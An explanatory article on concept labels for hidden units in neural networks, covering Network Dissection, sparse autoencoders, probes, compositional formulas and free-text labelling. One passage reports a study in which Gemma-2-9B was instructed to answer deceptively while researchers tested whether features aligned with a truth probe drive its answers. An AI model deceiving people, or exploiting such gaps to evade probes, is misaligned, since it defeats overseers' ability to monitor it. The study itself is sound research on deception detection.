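# Concept labels for hidden units in neural networks, from object detectors to parsing rules

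## What it means to label a hidden unit

A concept label is a word, phrase or logical formula that a researcher attaches to one part of a neural network to say what that part does. Examples are "chair" in an image classifier and "inside a quotation" in a language model. Such labels are a basic tool of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers choose how a network learns but do not specify what it learns. Any chair detector in an image classifier therefore developed during training, and researchers have to find it.

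Hinton argued in 1986 that networks learn features a person can interpret. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier. Soon afterwards Karpathy, Li and their colleagues inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation and line length. Since 2023 language models have written labels too, for hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) recount in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Labels are now easy to produce, but it still takes evidence to show that a label is faithful, meaning true of what the unit computes and not merely plausible to a reader. How much evidence is needed depends on what the label claims.

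### Activations and the four kinds of unit

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights set in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list on. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are activations. A unit is any part of the network that produces one number per input position, where a position is a patch of an image or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly, as any function that turns the network's input into a single number.

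The simplest unit is a neuron, one entry in a layer's list. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately:

$$h = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{h}\,W_1)\,W_2$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the output of attention, $W_1$ expands it (typically fourfold) and $W_2$ shrinks it again. Neuron $j$ is entry $j$ of the expanded list. A convolutional image network slides each small filter across the whole picture, and the corresponding unit is a channel, the grid of numbers that one filter produces.

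A direction is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, $w \cdot h$. Researchers usually learn the weights from labelled examples. To find a "stripes" direction, they collect activations on images with and without stripes, train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes this method, called concept activation vectors. The remaining kind of unit, the feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), also corresponds to a direction, but the SAE learns it without labelled examples.

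A unit "fires" when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, and the choice of threshold affects what the unit appears to detect. Feldhus and Kopf count a transformer neuron as firing whenever its activation is positive, while many other studies look only at about the top percentile of activations. The same neuron can look like a clear chair detector at its highest activations but match no clear concept at lower ones.

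### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. This makes them less natural things to label than they would be if each responded to only one kind. The best-known example is a neuron in the early image classifier InceptionV1 that no short label fits, because it responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

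The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to many concepts has been superposition. A network can use more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, and these directions overlap. This works tolerably because most concepts are absent from most inputs, so concepts with overlapping directions seldom interfere with each other. If this explanation is right, it is a mistake to label individual neurons instead of directions.

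An SAE is a second network that tries to recover the directions. It rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a few active features out of many. In its common form it encodes by

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and decodes by

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The SAE encodes activations by subtracting a fixed offset, multiplying by a matrix with one row per feature, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero (ReLU). It decodes by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each scaled by its activation $f_i$, and restoring the offset. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, with the directions held to a fixed length. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activation, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each input from few features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*,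 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and extracted more than 4,000 interpretable features from a layer of 512 neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reproduces a model's activations exactly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and the SAE's reconstructions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 to the real activations. A label on an SAE feature describes part of the SAE, which is a second network, and whatever the reconstruction leaves out has no label.

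In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the case for abandoning neurons, which he had helped to make. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most apparent polysemanticity is generalisation that observers failed to recognise. For example, one language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy" and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". His preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B classified about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative range, taken separately) as having one main job. Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the older GPT-2 XL, compared with the 1.7% that he could interpret in 2023.

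These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to the IBTimes UK article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata's colleagues concede part of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write that the verdict can depend on what someone takes a single concept to be, and that some neurons are polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which is independent support for treating neurons as serious candidates. A sparse basis can still require many neurons, though. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons Google's Gemma 3 models must keep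 on each token to hold their loss nearly steady, and the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Labeling neurons seems more justified than it did in 2023, but the 90% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who writes "chair" beside a unit, of whichever kind, could mean any of these:

- The unit fires on chairs.
- It fires on nothing else.
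- Later layers use it as a sign of chairs.
- It computes chairhood, and not a correlate such as four thin legs.

Labeling a hidden unit "chair" can mean several things, and one can be true without the others. A unit that fires on every image responds to all chairs, but also to everything else. If a unit fires only on one particular deck chair, it responds to nothing but chairs, yet it misses almost all of them. A unit could also track chairs perfectly while no later layer uses its output. And a unit that detects four thin legs could be exactly what the network relies on to classify an image as a chair. Later layers would then use it as a sign of chairs, even though it does not compute whether an object is a chair.

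The correlate problem is the hardest to see from data. If nearly all chairs in a collection of photographs have thin legs, and little else does, the photographs cannot show whether a unit detects chairs or thin legs. Separating the two labels takes images of office chairs on a single pedestal, which lack thin legs, and trestle tables, which have them. The cat-and-car neuron shows how long such an error can last. In a passage that thezvi reproduces in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata recalls opening the familiar grid of images and for once asking what single thing they might share. His answer was a V shape. The new label also explains why the neuron fires on fox faces and V-shaped flames, and why rounded shapes lower its activation. These cases are better evidence than another hundred cats and cars would have been, but "V shape" could itself be a correlate of something narrower.

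### Counting hits and misses

A researcher can check the first two claims on the list by counting. Suppose the researcher runs 1,000 images through a network, and 100 of them show chairs. The unit fires on 60 images, and 45 of those show chairs.

| | Chair | No chair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Unit silent | 55 | 885 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The label's precision is the share of chair images on which the unit fires: 45/100, or 0.45. Its recall is the share of images on which the unit fires that show a chair: 45/60, or 0.75. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of chair images on which the unit fires, divided by the number of images that show a chair or make the unit fire: 45/(60 + 100 − 45) = 45/115, or 0.39. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a chair on which the unit fires: 15/900, or about 0.017.

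So "fires on nothing else" is roughly right, but "fires on chairs" is wrong for most chair images. The result is still far better than chance, since a unit firing on 60 random images would catch only about six chairs. The tiny false-alarm rate is weak evidence for the label, because the rate is calculated over 900 chairless images and would be low even for a fairly unselective unit.

A different label may fit better. Suppose the unit fires on 42 of the 50 images that show wooden dining chairs, and on 58 of the 300 that show any furniture.

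| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining chair | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.019 |
| Chair | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.017 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.003 |

Recall and the false-alarm rate both favour "furniture", the vaguest of the three labels. Precision can favour a label that is too narrow, because a label that covers only a few of the images on which the unit fires can still score a perfect 1. IoU penalises labels that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. Network Dissection, which matched image channels to objects on a large scale, scored its labels by IoU.

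Papers use the terms precision and recall differently. The usage here follows Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the label as a predictor of when the unit fires. The label predicts firing on 100 chair images and is correct on 45 of them, so precision is 0.45. Papers that treat the unit as the detector swap the two terms. In their usage, the unit fires 60 times and is correct 45 times, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.45. IoU is the same either way. When a paper reports high precision for a label, it helps to check which denominator it used.

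### Encoded and used

These counts don't measure whether later layers use the unit. A layer encodes information if someone can recover it from the activations. This condition is easy to meet, since a layer that copied its input would encode everything in the input. The network uses the information if its output depends on it.

The standard instrument for detecting encoded information is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The researcher freezes the network, records activations $h$ on examples with and without the concept, and fits weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that

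$$p(\text{concept}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is high on one group and low on the other ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). Good accuracy on fresh examples shows that a weighted sum of activations suffices to recover the concept. Because the researcher trains the probe separately from the network, Lee and colleagues warn, the probe may rely on a correlation that the network ignores. This happens in practice. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021, as *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts, that probes can score highly on properties that a model does not need for its task. Failure is ambiguous too. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a failed linear probe may only mean that the information sits in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

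Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features that align with a truth probe are also the ones that affect the model's answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and took an existing probe that reads truth from one layer's activations. They ranked that layer's SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. They then ablated features by subtracting each one's contribution $f_i d_i$ from the layer. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

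Part of this gap comes from the method, since the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer and then measured that influence. The 6% is more informative because it shows that a feature can matter a lot to the probe and very little to the model. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and ablated on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The result covers only one model and one probe, but it is enough to show that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the network uses. The interchange intervention is a more specific test than ablation. It gives a unit the activation it had on another input and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts.

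### What a rule label adds

"Chair" is an object label, which names a kind of thing in the input that a person can point to. "Inside a quotation" is a different kind of label. The word "the" is the same inside a quotation and outside it, so whether a unit with this label fires can't depend on the current word alone and has to depend on what came earlier.

A label of this sort is a rule label, which names an operation on structure. Applying it implies three claims: a state is stored (whether a quotation is open), only a specific condition changes that state (a quotation mark), and the state affects later output (while the quotation is open, the network predicts a closing mark). A unit can appear to follow the rule without doing so. For example, a unit whose activation jumps at a quotation mark and fades over the next twenty words would score a high IoU on ordinary dialogue but fail on a long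 speech.

Labels for grammatical rules raise the same difficulty. If the label "keep the subject's number until its verb" is correct, the unit's activation should differ between "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and the difference should last until the verb. These phrases are a minimal pair (two inputs that differ only in the property under test). Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" should not affect the activation. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", replacing the unit's activation with its value from the singular sentence should shift the network's prediction from "are" towards "is". A simpler rule, "track the number of the latest noun", gives the same predictions when the subject is next to its verb, as it often is in ordinary English. Precision and recall on ordinary text will therefore barely distinguish the two rules, so researchers who study number units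 in language models build sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb.

The stored state also depends on the architecture. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and has to carry the subject's number forward in its activations. A transformer can use attention to retrieve the number from the subject's position when it predicts the verb. Finding no unit that holds the number between the subject and the verb therefore does not show that the transformer lacks the rule.

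## Matching units to objects in annotated images

An object label is easier to check than a rule label, because people can mark where the object is in an image. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a convolutional neural network (CNN) to name the scene in a photograph, such as a kitchen or a bedroom. Although they did not teach it about objects, some of its hidden units seemed to become detectors for lamps and other things found in those scenes. To identify these detectors, people had to look through the images that activated each unit most strongly, which takes too long for a large network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human judges with a formula that scores every unit in a layer against more than a thousand concepts.

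### How Network Dissection assigns a label

The method needs images already labelled with concepts. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which has 1,197 concepts. Annotators had outlined most of the objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, while a scene or texture label covers a whole image. Software added one of eleven colour names to every pixel. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The number of sample images per concept varies widely, averaging 59,250 for colours and 38 for scenes.

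The units here are channels, and each goes through the same steps:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the activation map $A_k(x)$, the grid of numbers that channel $k$ produces.
2. Choose a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image: $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the annotated image. Bilinear interpolation fills each new position with a weighted average of the nearest old ones.
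4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These active pixels form the mask $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare this mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry the label for concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over many images before the division, so each pairing of a channel with a concept gets a single score. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the channel with the highest-scoring one. They describe a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its channels detect.

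Because each channel has its own threshold, every channel is active on the same share of positions, its top 0.5%, whatever its usual range of activations. This includes channels that respond to nothing in particular. The label describes only the channel's strongest responses. Enlarging a coarse map also blurs its outlines, so a channel that located every chair correctly would still lose some IoU around the legs and edges.

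### What a score of 0.04 permits

According to Bau and colleagues, moving the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors in each network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That stability is enough for comparing networks, but judging whether a particular unit detects chairs requires knowing what a score of 0.04 means.

Suppose that chairs cover 2% of all pixels and that the unit is active on 0.5%. Let $o$ be their overlap, also as a percentage of all pixels. A score exactly at the cut-off requires

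$$\frac{o}{2 + 0.5 - o} = 0.04, \qquad \text{so} \qquad o = \frac{0.1}{1.04} \approx 0.096$$

About 19% of the active pixels then lie on chairs (0.096/0.5), and the unit covers about 5% of the chair pixels (0.096/2). In the terms defined earlier, the label has a recall of 0.19 and a precision of 0.05. So a unit can count as a chair detector while about four-fifths of its active area lies on something else. The overlap is still well above chance, because a unit that was active at random would have only 2% of its active pixels on chairs. Even if every active pixel lay on a chair, the IoU would be only 0.25 (0.5/2).

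The same cut-off is much stricter for concepts that fill more of the picture:

| Concept's share of all pixels | Active pixels on the concept at IoU 0.04 | Multiple of chance | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 15 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 19% | 10 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 81% | 8 | 0.05 |

A concept that covered more than 12.5% of the pixels could not reach 0.04, since 0.5/12.5 is 0.04. A low score for a concept like "wall" may therefore reflect how much of the area in photographs walls cover.

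This arithmetic simplifies the real procedure. Bau and colleagues calculate each score only on images with at least one label from the same category as the concept, because otherwise a photograph in which nobody had marked objects would count against every object label. But they set the threshold using all the images, so a unit can be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels that enter a given score, and the ceiling changes with that share. The best units also score far above the cut-off. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found bus and airplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25 in two deeper networks.

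Even a high score can't identify a concept that is missing from Broden. In AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), people described one conv4 unit as responding to windows, but the formula assigned it the texture "chequered". People described another unit as "horizontal lines", and the formula assigned it "crosswalk". Crosswalks are made of painted lines, so both descriptions fit most photographs of them. Broden has no label for horizontal lines, so the formula could not have assigned the simpler description.

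### What human raters thought of the labels

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. They used an AlexNet trained on scenes and compared the formula's labels with the descriptions people had written for its units in the 2014 work. Raters saw 15 images with the patches that most strongly activated a unit highlighted, along with a word or phrase. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether it came from a person or the formula.

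| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The formula does best at conv5, where raters accepted 71% of its labels, compared with 91% of the human ones. It does worst at conv1, where Broden's colours and textures suit only a minority of units. Zhou and colleagues also show that acceptance at conv5 varied widely by type of concept. Raters accepted 75% of the formula's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels. For scenes, they accepted 86% of the formula's labels and 81% of the human ones, although only 21 units were involved.

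The 71% figure is somewhat generous because it leaves out the 62 conv5 units for which raters had accepted no human description, and because the raters saw only each unit's strongest patches. A "yes" vote means the label is plausible for those patches. It gives no information about the unit's weaker activations or about how many lamps fail to activate a "lamp" unit.

### Rotating a layer

With 1,197 concepts to choose from, almost any number computed from a layer might match one of them. This was a serious possibility in 2017, because Szegedy and colleagues had reported four years earlier that individual high-level units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If they were right, the network's individual units would not be special.

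Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5 layer. At each position the channels form a list of 256 numbers, $f(x)$. They multiplied this list by a random rotation matrix $Q$, which turns every new unit into a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. Rotation loses no information, since multiplying by the transpose $Q^{\mathsf T}$ undoes it. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, one can define a new version of the later layers that undoes the rotation first:

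$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\mathsf T} r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated network gives the same answer as the original on every image. But when Bau and colleagues ran Network Dissection on the rotated units, they found 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number of detectors by less.

The extended study repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both. To check whether later layers could learn from rotated units without a built-in correction, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of a scene network and retrained the top ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the originals.

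The number of detectors differed greatly before and after the rotation, even though the images, concepts and cut-off stayed the same. This is strong evidence that labels do not come merely from having a long list of concepts. Training had lined up some concepts with individual channels. The original and rotated networks had identical outputs, so the experiment also shows that a network's accuracy does not indicate how many of its units a person can label.

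The rotation experiment compared channels with random directions, so it does not show that channels are the best units to label. If superposition is right, a random rotation in 256 dimensions will almost never produce the directions that represent concepts. The experiment did not test directions found by a sparse autoencoder or a probe.

The experiment also doesn't show that any single label is correct. The rotated layer still had about a fifth as many unique detectors as the original, so a direction that training never singled out can sometimes pass the 0.04 test. (The measure counts different concepts, so part of the drop could also come from rotated units that share a label.) The top images for one rotated unit in the extended study looked like a highly consistent set of heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the original "head" channel, a difference that the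 top images alone would not have revealed.

Networks trained on different tasks develop different detectors, which gives further reason to think that the labels reflect learning. A scoring method that found concepts everywhere would not produce these differences. Bau and colleagues examined a network trained to colour in grey photographs. Its input contained no colour, and it developed almost no colour detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on single objects, which makes sense because a scene contains many objects.

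### Labels built with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection labels each unit with one concept, which is a poor fit for a unit that responds to several related things. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas extended the method to logical formulas. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, and kept the Broden annotations and the 0.5% threshold. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. The search starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU. It then extends each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length.

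For unit 483 the search went like this:

| Label | IoU |
|---|---|
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

The last formula describes water that is green, brown or white, which is a more interesting claim than "water". But judging by IoU alone, the evidence for the "NOT blue" part is thin. Adding it raises the IoU by 0.01, and elsewhere in the paper the same formula has an IoU of 0.13.

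Mu and Andreas got better evidence by changing the image. Unit 483 contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole", so if its label is right, blue water should make this answer less likely. When they turned the water in a swimming-hole picture blue, the network answered "grotto". But several other networks, which don't contain unit 483, also changed their answers, which Mu and Andreas take as a sign of a bias in the training photographs. The prediction was right, but the test does not isolate what this unit contributes.

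Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this rise is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas also allows all the shorter ones, so its best score on the same images can never go down. Measuring how much of the gain is real would require scoring the formulas on new images.

Individual cases are more persuasive than the average. Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for the same unit included pitches, courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. "Sports ground" is clearly a better description than "bullring". Mu and Andreas read the formulas for a random sample of 128 units and judged that 69% of the units had learned some meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic. Telling meaningful units from polysemantic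 ones takes human judgement. The objects in the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks, though they look unrelated at first. For 28 of the 88 units they judged meaningful, Mu and Andreas found that the images share something visible that the words in the formula do not express.

The same search works on text. Mu and Andreas applied it to a model that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech, and a unit counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. One unit's formula was mainly "the hypothesis contains 'nobody'", with an IoU of 0.465. Another had an IoU of 0.586, the highest among the paper's examples, but its formula required little more than a noun in the premise and the absence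 of a few words, which is true of most sentence pairs. When a unit fires often, a label that is true of nearly everything gets a high IoU, so scores from different thresholds are not comparable.

Even with logical operators, a label such as "the hypothesis contains 'nobody' and the premise does not contain 'hair'" only describes a kind of input, so it is not a rule label. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

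### Labels from a hierarchy of two million classes

Formulas can only combine concepts that are already in Broden. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) drew their labels from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They trained a ResNet50V2 network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, then labelled the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. Each of these neurons gives a single number for the whole image, so there is no activation map to compare with annotated outlines.

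Their method, concept induction, looks for a description that separates two groups of images. For each neuron, the positive group $P$ contains the images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative group $N$ contains those that reach at most 20%. Dalal and colleagues matched the objects marked in each image to classes in the hierarchy. The software can then reason from one class to another. If an image contains a skyscraper, and the hierarchy lists skyscrapers under buildings, it follows that the image contains a building, even if no annotator wrote that word. The software searches for a description $E$ that holds for the positive images and not for the negative ones, and ranks the candidates by coverage:

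$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{\text{images in } P \text{ that fit } E \; + \; \text{images in } N \text{ that do not fit } E}{\text{all images in } P \text{ and } N}$$

One attraction of this approach is that a person can follow every step of the reasoning. But the steps explain why a label fits a set of images, not why the neuron fired on them.

Coverage was a poor guide to whether a label was right. The negative group is much larger than the positive one, so a description that fits almost no image can score close to 1. The label for neuron 60, "paper towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but when Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for that label, none of the 87 photographs they tested activated the neuron.

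Dalal and colleagues used the fresh photographs from this search to test the labels. They accepted a label if at least 80% of its photographs activated the neuron, and 20 of the 64 neurons passed. On a separate held-out set of photographs, 19 of the 20 responded significantly more strongly to the labelled concept than to other images. The exception was the neuron labelled "building", which responded to 81% of the building photographs but also to 73% of the rest.

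Significance is a low bar here, because a neuron can respond more strongly to its concept and still fire on most other images. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often this happens at different thresholds, which they set as a percentage of each neuron's maximum activation:

| Label and neurons | Concept images, any activation | Other images, any activation | Other images, above 20% | Other images, above 40% | Other images, above 60% |
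|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation (43) | 96% | 85% | 58% | 20% | 3% |
| Skyscraper (54) | 99% | 70% | 27% | 7% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper (22, 26, 54 and 63 together) | 81% | 13% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms. It must also miss some images that contain the concept, but the first column does not show how many because it counts any activation. Requiring several neurons to fire together looks more promising. The four skyscraper neurons fire together on 81% of the skyscraper photographs and on only 13% of the others.

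Both papers misread these error rates. For a neuron labelled "buffet", 12.4% of the images without a buffet push the activation above the 20% threshold. Dalal and colleagues conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections at this threshold are wrong, but that share also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose that 10 images in 1,000 show a buffet and the neuron fires on all of them. If it also fires on 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123 images, then about 92% of its detections are wrong.

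The estimate did not hold for other photographs either. In a set of 1,050 images annotated by paid workers, false alarms were less common than estimated for many of the labels, but the rate for "buffet" was 25.8%, about twice the supposed maximum.

### The dispute over "object detector"

Because the cut-off is low and the false-alarm rates are high, it is unclear whether any of these units should be called a detector. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that none should.

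Gale and colleagues first examined the criterion from the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues. In that study, people looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and said what the important part of each image showed. If more than 75% showed the same object, the unit counted as a detector for it. Gale and colleagues replaced the human answers with the class labels from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 object classes. They recorded the activations of 5,210 hidden units on the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, so they can't have counted the network's mistakes against its units.

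Of the 60 images that most strongly activate one unit in layer fc6, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so the unit easily meets the 75% criterion. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, and a threshold that admits only the top 60 images includes just 5% of them. 72 of the Monarchs do not activate the unit at all.

Gale and colleagues also measured what percentage of a class's images activate a unit more strongly than every image of any other class. The best result was 8%, for another Monarch unit; at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than the other 92% of Monarch images did. Gale and colleagues call this 8% recall at perfect precision, which in the usage followed here is a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 1.

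A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also far more other images. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues took the share of a class on which a unit fires and subtracted the share of all other images on which it fires. The top unit scored 0.91, again for Monarchs. They report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarchs, which is slightly too high to fit their other numbers. A unit scoring 0.91 can fire on at most 9% of the roughly 720,000 other images, or about 65,000, so the share of false alarms should be 98% or less. Even with this correction, the unit is a poor way to tell whether a picture shows a Monarch.

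Units that Network Dissection had picked out did no better. Gale and colleagues tested its bus detectors on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. In one network, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly. The best bus unit in any of the three networks had 58. Some of the conflict arises because Network Dissection counts pixels in Broden, while Gale and colleagues counted whole photographs in a collection that gives each photograph one class. If a unit responds to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light", the response counts as a false alarm.

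Gale and colleagues accept that where to draw the line is "a terminological point". On the strictest view, a detector fires on every member of a class and on nothing else. Some units in small recurrent networks do behave like this for single letters or words. They also consider a more moderate standard, under which there must be some threshold at which hits outnumber misses and also outnumber false alarms. This can be turned into an IoU. If misses and false alarms are each fewer than the hits, then

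$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

Network Dissection's cut-off is 0.04. Scores for pixels and for whole images are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to show that the two uses of "detector" mean very different things.

The best defence of the looser use is that the objects are rare. Monarchs make up fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the photographs, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are butterflies. The unit that scored 0.91 is at least eleven times as likely to fire on a Monarch as on another image. Among 100 random photographs from the bus test one would expect 0.3 buses, and the best unit had 58. Those are very strong associations. Perfect precision is also a harsh test, since a single odd or mislabelled photograph among hundreds of thousands can ruin a unit's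 score. (Allowing 5% false alarms did not help much, however.)

A single unit also doesn't have to identify an object by itself. Later layers add up evidence from many units, and the skyscraper neurons show how several poor detectors can make a fairly good one. Gale and colleagues themselves note that removing the most selective units tends to hurt recognition of the matching classes more than of others, which suggests that the network uses the association.

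This defence seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than most readers will take from "butterfly detector". It shows that the unit provides evidence about butterflies, but we still can't conclude from the unit's firing that a butterfly is present. It also leaves open what the unit responds to. Gale and colleagues suspect an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes, and the counts don't rule this out. Much of the argument could have been avoided by publishing the numbers with the label, for example "Monarch butterfly: 59 of the top 60 images, 5% of all Monarchs".

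## Writing labels with vision and language models

Network Dissection could not label a unit "horizontal lines", because nobody had annotated horizontal lines in Broden. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this limit by training a model to write labels in free text. One unit they studied activates on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass, which no single entry in a list of objects could describe. But a written label depends on which of the unit's activations the labelling model receives, and on how a reader interprets the words.

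### From word lists to captions

Their method, MILAN, collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and highlights the regions where its activation is in the top 1%. To learn how people describe such sets, Hernandez and colleagues took about 20,000 units from seven vision models and asked three online workers per unit what the highlighted regions had in common. They trained two models on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ for the image set $E$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability of that description for any unit. MILAN looks for the description with the highest score:

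$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the score measures how much likelier a description is for this unit than for units in general, which favours specific labels. It also penalises common words like "the" and produces broken sentences, so Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.2$. This makes vague labels more likely to be chosen. Suppose people would describe a set as "animals" with probability 0.10 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.02, while the probabilities for units in general are 0.05 and 0.0005. At $\lambda = 1$, "grass near animals" scores higher because it is 40 times as likely as usual, while "animals" is only twice as likely. At $\lambda = 0.2$, "animals" scores higher, with −1.7 against −2.4.

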